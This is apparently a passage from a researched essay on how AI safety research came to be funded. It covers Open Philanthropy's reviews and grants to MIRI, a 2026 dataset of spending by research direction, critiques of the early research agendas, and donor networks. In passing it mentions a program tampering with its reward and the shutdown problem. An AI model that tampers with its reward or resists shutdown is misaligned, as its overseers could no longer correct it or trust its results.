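Open Philanthropy asked the four advisers to judge MIRI's work while they were finishing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

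The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper on reasoning about similar programs. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years, which was the case Open Philanthropy thought most urgent.

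The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but recommended $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant up to then. The foundation thought a case could be made for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million. It still gave something because its verdict might be wrong, few other donors would pay for such unusual work, and MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

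This review was more thorough than most small charities receive, but it was not fully independent. The outside academics judged only how much progress MIRI had made, while the four advisers, who had just published a competing agenda, judged whether the research was relevant to AI risk at all. The advisers may well have been right, since hardly anyone else knew both subjects. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest and had collaborated with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress.

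The later grants were much larger.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Wider benefits, despite doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | The combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The combined judgments of a committee |

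The 2017 increase followed a review by one machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several others in the field.

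In 2019 Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments had changed little, and it let its committee for effective altruism support decide how much to give MIRI. It did the same in 2020. The 2020 grant and the money left from the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget (MIRI 2020) and nearly nine times the annual rate of the first grant.

Expert judgment clearly limited the first grant, but it can't explain most of the later growth. Dewey's reasoning in 2017 shows how funding could grow while doubts remained. He estimated about a 10% chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help developers build aligned systems, after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary. He thought this was enough to support some of the work, especially as other funders were likely to neglect it. Like the broader argument from stakes,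 this reasoning sets no upper limit on funding, but Dewey himself thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about funding more of this research there.

The later grants also supported lines of research that MIRI had started besides agent foundations. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep much of its new work private, so outside experts could not review that work as they had reviewed the five results in 2016.

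### Spending by research direction

The MIRI grants are unusually well documented. The most detailed breakdown of the whole field by research direction is a July 2026 dataset covering 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. Its compiler recorded 79 grants, totaling $763.6 million, in which a named funder paid or promised a specific sum, and assigned most of them to one direction each. The compiler also searched research papers for keywords to estimate how much attention each direction received.

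| Direction | Recorded grants, 2005 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million |
| Evaluations of AI systems | $96.7 million |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million |
| Learning from human feedback | None |
| No single safety direction | $83.6 million |

Most of this money came after 2020. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and OpenAI made up $85 million of the roughly $128 million given in 2014–2019, and neither grant was for a particular line of technical research. In those years donors mainly funded institutions, in line with the preparation argument, rather than work on specific technical questions. Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, received almost all their money in 2024 and 2025, when governments began to fund them.

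Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, received about 0.14% of the recorded grants, yet the dataset's count of papers on it rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The small share of grants doesn't necessarily mean that donors neglected it. Olah did much of the pioneering work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers. General grants to university centres may also have paid for interpretability work without being listed under that heading.

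The dataset has other weaknesses. It includes only what its compiler found, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. It dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late, and so omits the institute's early plan to build an AI itself. It sometimes lists government programmes at their announced budgets, which may differ from what they spend. The compiler reports a smooth rise in annual spending on AI governance, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but these figures seem to leave out CSET's $55 million in 2019.

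Philosophy, strategy and agent foundations fell from 67% of the events the compiler counted in 2005–2013 (six of nine) to 6% in 2024–2026. Nine events is a small sample, but agent foundations did decline. The compiler found few agent foundations events after 2021, and in 2024 MIRI shifted its main effort from research to communications and policy.

### What the agendas left out

Critics attacked the machine-learning programme for ignoring both existential risk and ordinary harm. Andrew Critch, who had helped develop logical induction, and David Krueger, who had commented on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted researchers to discuss extinction openly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. This was slightly overstated, since MIRI's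 agenda also appeared under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, but it fairly describes the agendas that mainstream researchers were reading.

They suggested four causes:

- Preventing extinction involves so many people that no single researcher can easily adopt it as a goal.
- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most relevant research also helps with smaller problems, so its authors tend to explain it with those.
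- The association with science fiction deterred some academics.

The last two result from how researchers had to justify their work. Critch and Krueger did not mind the third, which they called "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to useful collaboration. But they warned that a method could give people a false sense of security if it works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones. A researcher who has justified a project entirely by its present usefulness has less reason to check whether the method will fail on those later systems.

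Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, thought the 2016 agenda was too far removed from real accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could monitor operators but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but relied on it too much. In both cases a technical safeguard existed, but people did not use it properly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar complaint about more recent work, arguing that safety depends on organisations and incentives as well as on technology.

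These cases show that the five problems don't account for all AI accidents. The technical research could still be useful, since Uber's software had also failed to identify the pedestrian, and better software might have saved her life. Amodei and his colleagues had also said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy, which their agenda did not cover.

Both sets of critics found the cleaning robot example too simple, because safety in it means carrying out the good intentions of a single designer. Raji and Dobbe objected that companies sometimes knowingly profit from harming others. Seventeen of the 29 research directions that Critch and Krueger proposed involve several people, several AI systems or both. The cleaning robot made the subject easy to explain to engineers, but it drew attention away from conflicts over whose intentions a system should serve.

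Research on safety and research on ethics, which deals with problems such as bias and accountability, also developed largely apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two.

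The division is real, but the headline figure of 83.1% overstates it. The published percentages are consistent if that figure excludes every collaboration with an author whose papers matched both sets of keywords, and such authors made up 51% of the network. If the remaining authors were paired at random, about half of their collaborations would still fall within one community. People also tend to write papers with others in their speciality, whatever they think of existential risk. Because the study starts in 2020, it can't show whether the funders' earlier justifications caused the split.

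Developing outside universities also had drawbacks for agent foundations research. Much of MIRI's work did not belong to any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy found few people who were clearly qualified to judge it. Peer review would have provided criticism year by year, but MIRI instead received a great deal of it at once from a donor deciding on a grant. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of association with it. But independence let MIRI spend years on a problem that no university department wanted, whereas FHI's researchers had to write papers that other academics would recognise.

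### Reasons, tools and people

The growth of deep learning also influenced the research. Between 2012 and 2020, researchers gained much better systems to experiment on, and many more people learned to use them. These changes would have favoured machine-learning safety even if every donor had kept talking about superintelligence.

MIRI's history supports this explanation. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda on machine learning, although its reasons for worrying about AI had not changed. MIRI thought it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with the systems of the time. Work on agent foundations declined after MIRI received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, so a shortage of money does not explain the decline well. By then large neural networks looked like the most likely route to powerful AI, and it was hard to connect them to theorems about ideal reasoners.

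Learning from human feedback is an even clearer case. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and trained programs using a reward learned from the answers. This was one approach to scalable oversight. The method spread mainly because it was commercially useful. Companies later used it to make chatbots more helpful, and the number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The July 2026 dataset records no grants for it, although Open Philanthropy's general support for OpenAI may have paid for some of the early work.

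The justifications probably had more effect on who joined the field. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, only one member of its staff, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of machine learning. People with that experience usually worked at companies and universities, where colleagues might think less of them for discussing superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave them a respectable way to describe the work. Some would have studied reliability anyway, but others could now work on a problem that had worried them privately.

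The reasons researchers gave for their work may also have affected which problems they emphasised. In 2016 Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley had similar tools to Dario Amodei and his colleagues, and the two groups knew each other's work. Russell spoke openly about the long-term danger, and his group wrote a paper on the off-switch game, a model of the shutdown problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, mentioned that problem only in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". Perhaps they left it to Russell's group, which was already studying it, but work on it was also hard to justify by its practical use at the time.

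## Did the arguments bring in the money, or did something else?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, warned for years that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity, but annual contributions to it did not pass $1 million until 2012. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised almost six times what MIRI and FHI together had spent the year before. Holden Karnofsky, whose change of mind led to the largest grants, thought the argument had improved only a little. He wrote for Open Philanthropy that the message of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "very similar" to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully.

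Three other things might explain the funding: rapid progress in deep learning after 2012, the wealth of a few technology entrepreneurs, and a close social network in which donors found their advisers and grantees.

### What the dates show

| Year | AI results | Donors' wealth | Experts and advisers | Money for work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | No comparable breakthrough | eBay buys PayPal (2002) and Skype (2005), enriching Thiel, Musk and Tallinn | AAAI panel is sceptical (2009) | Singularity Institute's budget is $541,080 (2009) |
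| 2011 | | Moskovitz and Tuna set up Good Ventures | | Institute receives $664,211 in contributions |
| 2012 | Deep learning wins the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin | Facebook's shares start trading (May) | Karnofsky advises against giving to the institute (May) | Institute receives $1.0 million |
| 2014 | | | *Superintelligence* appears; Stuart Russell accepts its central worry | FHI and MIRI spend $1.75 million |
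| 2015 | Image-recognition errors fall below a trained person's | | Open letter (January) | Musk promises $10 million (January); Leverhulme gives £10 million (December) |
| 2016 | A program beats one of the best Go players (March) | | Karnofsky makes AI a priority (May) | Russell's centre receives $5.6 million |
| 2017 | | | | OpenAI receives $30 million |

The argument, the wealth and the personal contacts all existed well before the large grants. Thiel and Musk had been rich since 2002. Karnofsky met two of the institute's supporters, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, after he co-founded GiveWell in 2007, and they pointed him to Bostrom's writing. He attended the Singularity Summit in 2011. None of this produced a large grant at the time, so neither the argument nor wealth nor personal contact was enough on its own.

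Deep learning's success is the best candidate for what brought in the money, because it was new and large gifts followed within about three years. But other things changed in the same period. Facebook's flotation made Moskovitz's fortune easier to spend, Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more AI researchers, and a university press published Bostrom's book. Nobody can test whether the money would still have arrived if one of these changes had not happened.

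The order of events can also mislead. Musk promised his money four days after the open letter, but he had already been worried about AI for months. Dates are more useful for ruling out causes. In June 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky already suspected that AI researchers had no good reason for ignoring the danger. The book's reception strengthened that suspicion but can't have started it.

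A grant needs a donor who has money and finds the case convincing. Because every grant depends on both the money and the argument, it would be a mistake to ask what percentage of the funding each explains.

### Progress in deep learning

Deep learning is only partly a rival explanation for the funding, because it also supported one of the arguments' premises. The case for early work is stronger if powerful AI may arrive within twenty years, and rapid progress in image recognition and Go made that more likely. A donor could therefore have reasonably ignored the warnings in 2005 and acted on them in 2015.

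Donors may also have been following a fashion. Karnofsky's account partly supports this. He wrote that "seeing the excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning" had weakened his earlier objections. Excitement among researchers is some evidence of progress, but weaker evidence than the results themselves. He also said deep learning influenced him less than discovering that experts lacked the strong counterarguments he had expected.

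Progress in AI is a poor explanation for who received the money. MIRI's grants grew even though its main research had little to do with deep learning and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the research would help much. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the July 2026 dataset of grants and papers, also found that money and scientific attention seldom coincided.

Events after 2020 give the progress explanation more support. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023, after chatbots had shown the public what AI could do. Investors also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, hoping for a return. These funders had many reasons to act besides friendship with the field's founders. But they were not wholly independent of the earlier donors, because people those donors had supported were by then advising governments.

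### A few very rich donors

The same dataset describes AI safety before 2023 as a "one-donor field". That is a slight exaggeration, since Musk, Tallinn and the Leverhulme Trust also gave substantial sums, but two Open Philanthropy grants made up about two-thirds of the money the dataset records for 2014–2019. If Moskovitz and Tuna had chosen a different adviser, the total might have been a small fraction of what it was.

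With so few donors, the amount of money is poor evidence of how convincing the argument was. Suppose each very rich person who hears it has a 5% chance of deciding to fund the work. If ten hear it, the chance that at least one pays is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If each billionaire who heard the argument had an independent 5% chance of funding the work, and fifty heard it, the chance that at least one would fund it is about 92%. The percentages are invented, but they show how a boom in technology fortunes could have raised funding even if the argument became no more persuasive. The field needed to convince only its most receptive billionaire, rather than a research council's committee.

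One donor's gift could also have discouraged another. In early 2015, just as Karnofsky was starting to find AI risk important, he wondered whether Musk's money and the attention to *Superintelligence* meant that it was no longer neglected. He went ahead after looking more closely at the field, but a foundation that cared more about whether a cause was neglected might not have.

The Leverhulme grant is the best evidence that the case could persuade funders outside this small group. The Trust awarded it through a competition and had no special interest in AI. But the applicants had combined the long-term danger with drones and other near-term subjects, so the grant does not show that the long-term case would have won alone. Funding also came before academic recognition. Donors had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety by 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus,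 Dean and colleagues, 2021) still called it "a nascent research community" with no independent conference, though it had regular workshops at the large AI conferences.

### Friends as advisers and grantees

Social ties explain who received money better than they explain when it came. Karnofsky long kept his distance from the people who had introduced him to AI risk, because he thought they were difficult to work with and bad at running organisations. He enjoyed their explicit, argumentative style, but thought that enjoying it might be a weakness, and tried to become more like successful people and less like those who seemed to "speak my language". If he simply funded his friends, his resistance to them from 2007 until about 2014 still needs explaining.

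By 2016 he had come to see effective altruists as his foundation's natural "peer group". He also wrote that one of the best things philanthropists can do is support people who deeply share their values and help communities of such people grow. So when critics point out that money went to a particular community, they are partly describing the foundation's stated policy. The policy is sensible in that people who share a donor's goals can help find projects that nobody else is looking for, but it also makes the donor less likely to hear from people who think those goals are wrong.

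Similar ties persisted after 2020. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who live, work and socialise together in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. For example, Paul Christiano, whose research centre started the evaluation group METR, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism more creditable but also shows how far the donor's money reaches.

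People in the field defend these ties as efficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger but can just message someone he knows. The time saved matters if advanced AI may arrive soon, and in 2015 there were few strangers to choose from. But each round of grants gives insiders more experience and better references, which makes the next outsider look riskier by comparison.

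### How scholars studied the movement

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the field's "epistemic culture", the shared values and habits by which its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, they examined four sites: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

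These activities reinforce each other. Careers advisers send students towards AI safety, forecasters tell them it is urgent, research papers give them problems to work on, and prizes reward good answers. The same students may later advise a company or government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls the study an ethnography and uses it to warn about intellectual "monoculture". The study is good evidence of how the community, once it existed, recruited members and sustained itself. It is less useful for explaining why the first large donors gave, since much of the system it describes grew with their money.

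*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) examines how the movement presented itself. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, watched its online discussions for four years without taking part and analysed 4,836 texts, including forum posts, tax forms and deleted web pages recovered from archives. Gleiberman did not interview members, partly because the Centre for Effective Altruism coached them on talking to outsiders.

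The paper argues that effective altruism had two messages. The public heard mainly about cheap, proven ways to help poor people, such as bed nets against malaria, while committed members discussed AI and human extinction. Vague phrases such as "doing good" covered both. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote approvingly in 2012 that newcomers often began with poverty or animal suffering and then came to accept the arguments about existential risk. The two causes were already connected in 2007, when Toby Ord thought of Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to fight poverty. Ord was working at FHI at the time, and Bostrom helped to design the society's first logo.

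Gleiberman makes a convincing case that concern about AI was not a late addition to the movement. It is harder to establish that the movement's leaders used poverty as bait, because people can sincerely care about both causes and mention the more familiar one first. Gleiberman accepts that members were sincere. The bait theory also fits students recruited through university groups better than it fits the largest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. They came to AI through GiveWell, which was known for its work on poverty, but GiveWell's co-founder publicly attacked the Singularity Institute in 2012 and publicly announced in 2016 that he had changed his mind. GiveWell's reputation probably helped work on AI risk get their money without anybody having planned it.

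In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, looked at promises more than warnings. He compared popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful new bodies in a perfect kingdom, while in the modern books, evolution will soon free people from their bodies and their minds will live for ever in computers. Geraci argued that this familiar story helped such ideas win attention and money. His example was Singularity University, which Google helped to fund and which had over 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places.

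Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30% had read at least one of these books. But this does not show that the books influenced any grant. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. His account is consistent with the fact that the Singularity Institute got much of its publicity from a conference it had started with Kurzweil.

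The most severe criticism came in 2024 from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher. They traced the pursuit of general AI to overlapping ideologies they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these ideas have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build general AI, and that talk of "safety" helps those people evade accountability. They wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those properly.

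Many early supporters of AI risk work belonged to several of these movements. This may explain who listened first, but it only partly explains when the money came. Transhumanism and singularitarianism were already active in the early 2000s, when AI risk attracted little money. Effective altruism, however, became a movement only in 2012, shortly before the large grants. The theory also doesn't explain why researchers with no known ties to these movements signed the open letter. The charge about accountability applies better to companies building AI than to MIRI, which had little money and no product to sell in its first decade.

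The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a related charge in their book *The AI Con*. In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, they accepted that some people who sign warnings about AI are genuinely worried, but called others' warnings "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. Such warnings probably did make AI look more impressive to some investors. But the desire for profit is a weak explanation of the early funding, because in 2005 there were better ways to get rich than warning people about AI.

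### What the replies answer

Open Philanthropy's defenders can point out that it published its doubts about MIRI. It said it made the first grant "despite our strong reservations", and it repeated its doubts when it renewed the grant. It also paid outside academics to review MIRI's work. A funder that wanted only to reward its friends would be unlikely to publish such an unflattering assessment of them.

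But this candour did not make the funding decision independent, because no outside panel decided whether AI risk deserved the money. The outside academics judged only the quality of MIRI's results. Later rules required Open Philanthropy's grant investigators to disclose relatives, partners, close friends and former employers whose interests might overlap with their grants, and its lawyers listed the conflicts that needed action. The foundation told investigators to update these disclosures at least once a year. The rules probably reduced favouritism, but outsiders had little way to check, since the foundation had largely stopped publishing such relationships in 2017.

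An idea's social origin does not settle whether it is true, so the fact that transhumanists took up AI risk first is not enough reason to reject it. An experimenter can check whether a program tampers with its reward without knowing anything about who predicted it.

Origins still matter when a funder relies on people's judgment because no experiment is available. If the errors of *n* advisers have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

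n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisers. For six advisers and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.7. A hundred advisers with the same correlation would be worth just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation among the six young researchers behind Karnofsky's forecast, and their forecast has held up well. But the calculation explains why one informed sceptic from outside the circle could have been worth more to him than dozens of extra friends.

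The critics are also right that a small group chose which possible harms deserved the money. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of the future that influence research agendas and funding. A funder who pictures human extinction will pay for different work from one who pictures a biased welfare system, even if both reason carefully. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the criticism to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies now publish, arguing that they are designed internally instead of through democratic deliberation. Publishing a grant's rationale lets outsiders criticise the decision but doesn't give them a part in making it.

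### A comparison with nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had also attracted money before anyone could know whether its largest promises or dangers were real. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on the subject. The dates give this claim only limited support. Members of Congress introduced the 2003 bill two months before Kurzweil testified, and they talked much more about jobs and a trillion-dollar market than about transcending biology. Geraci's better evidence is that two National Science Foundation officials, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, organised conferences on using technology to enhance people, and that Bainbridge helped found a group that hoped to upload human minds. Even so, this does not show how much of the budget depended on their beliefs.

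The 2003 law authorised about $3.68 billion over four years, mainly because of the benefits expected from nanotechnology. The two centres that studied nanotechnology's effects on society received roughly $2.2 million a year between them. That was 0.6% of what the law authorised the National Science Foundation to spend on nanotechnology in 2005, but more than FHI and MIRI together spent in 2014.

The nanotechnology centres got their money because Congress was already paying for a large research programme and wanted to avoid a public backlash against it. They did not need a sympathetic billionaire, and nobody had built the self-replicating robots that worried the public. Work on AI risk had no comparable research programme to join in 2005. Even after private investment in AI grew, work on its dangers received only $6.56 million in 2016, against about $5 billion in deals with AI start-ups. The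 categories are not quite the same, and the nanotechnology figure leaves out research on toxic materials, but in both fields development received well over a hundred times as much money as the study of what might go wrong.
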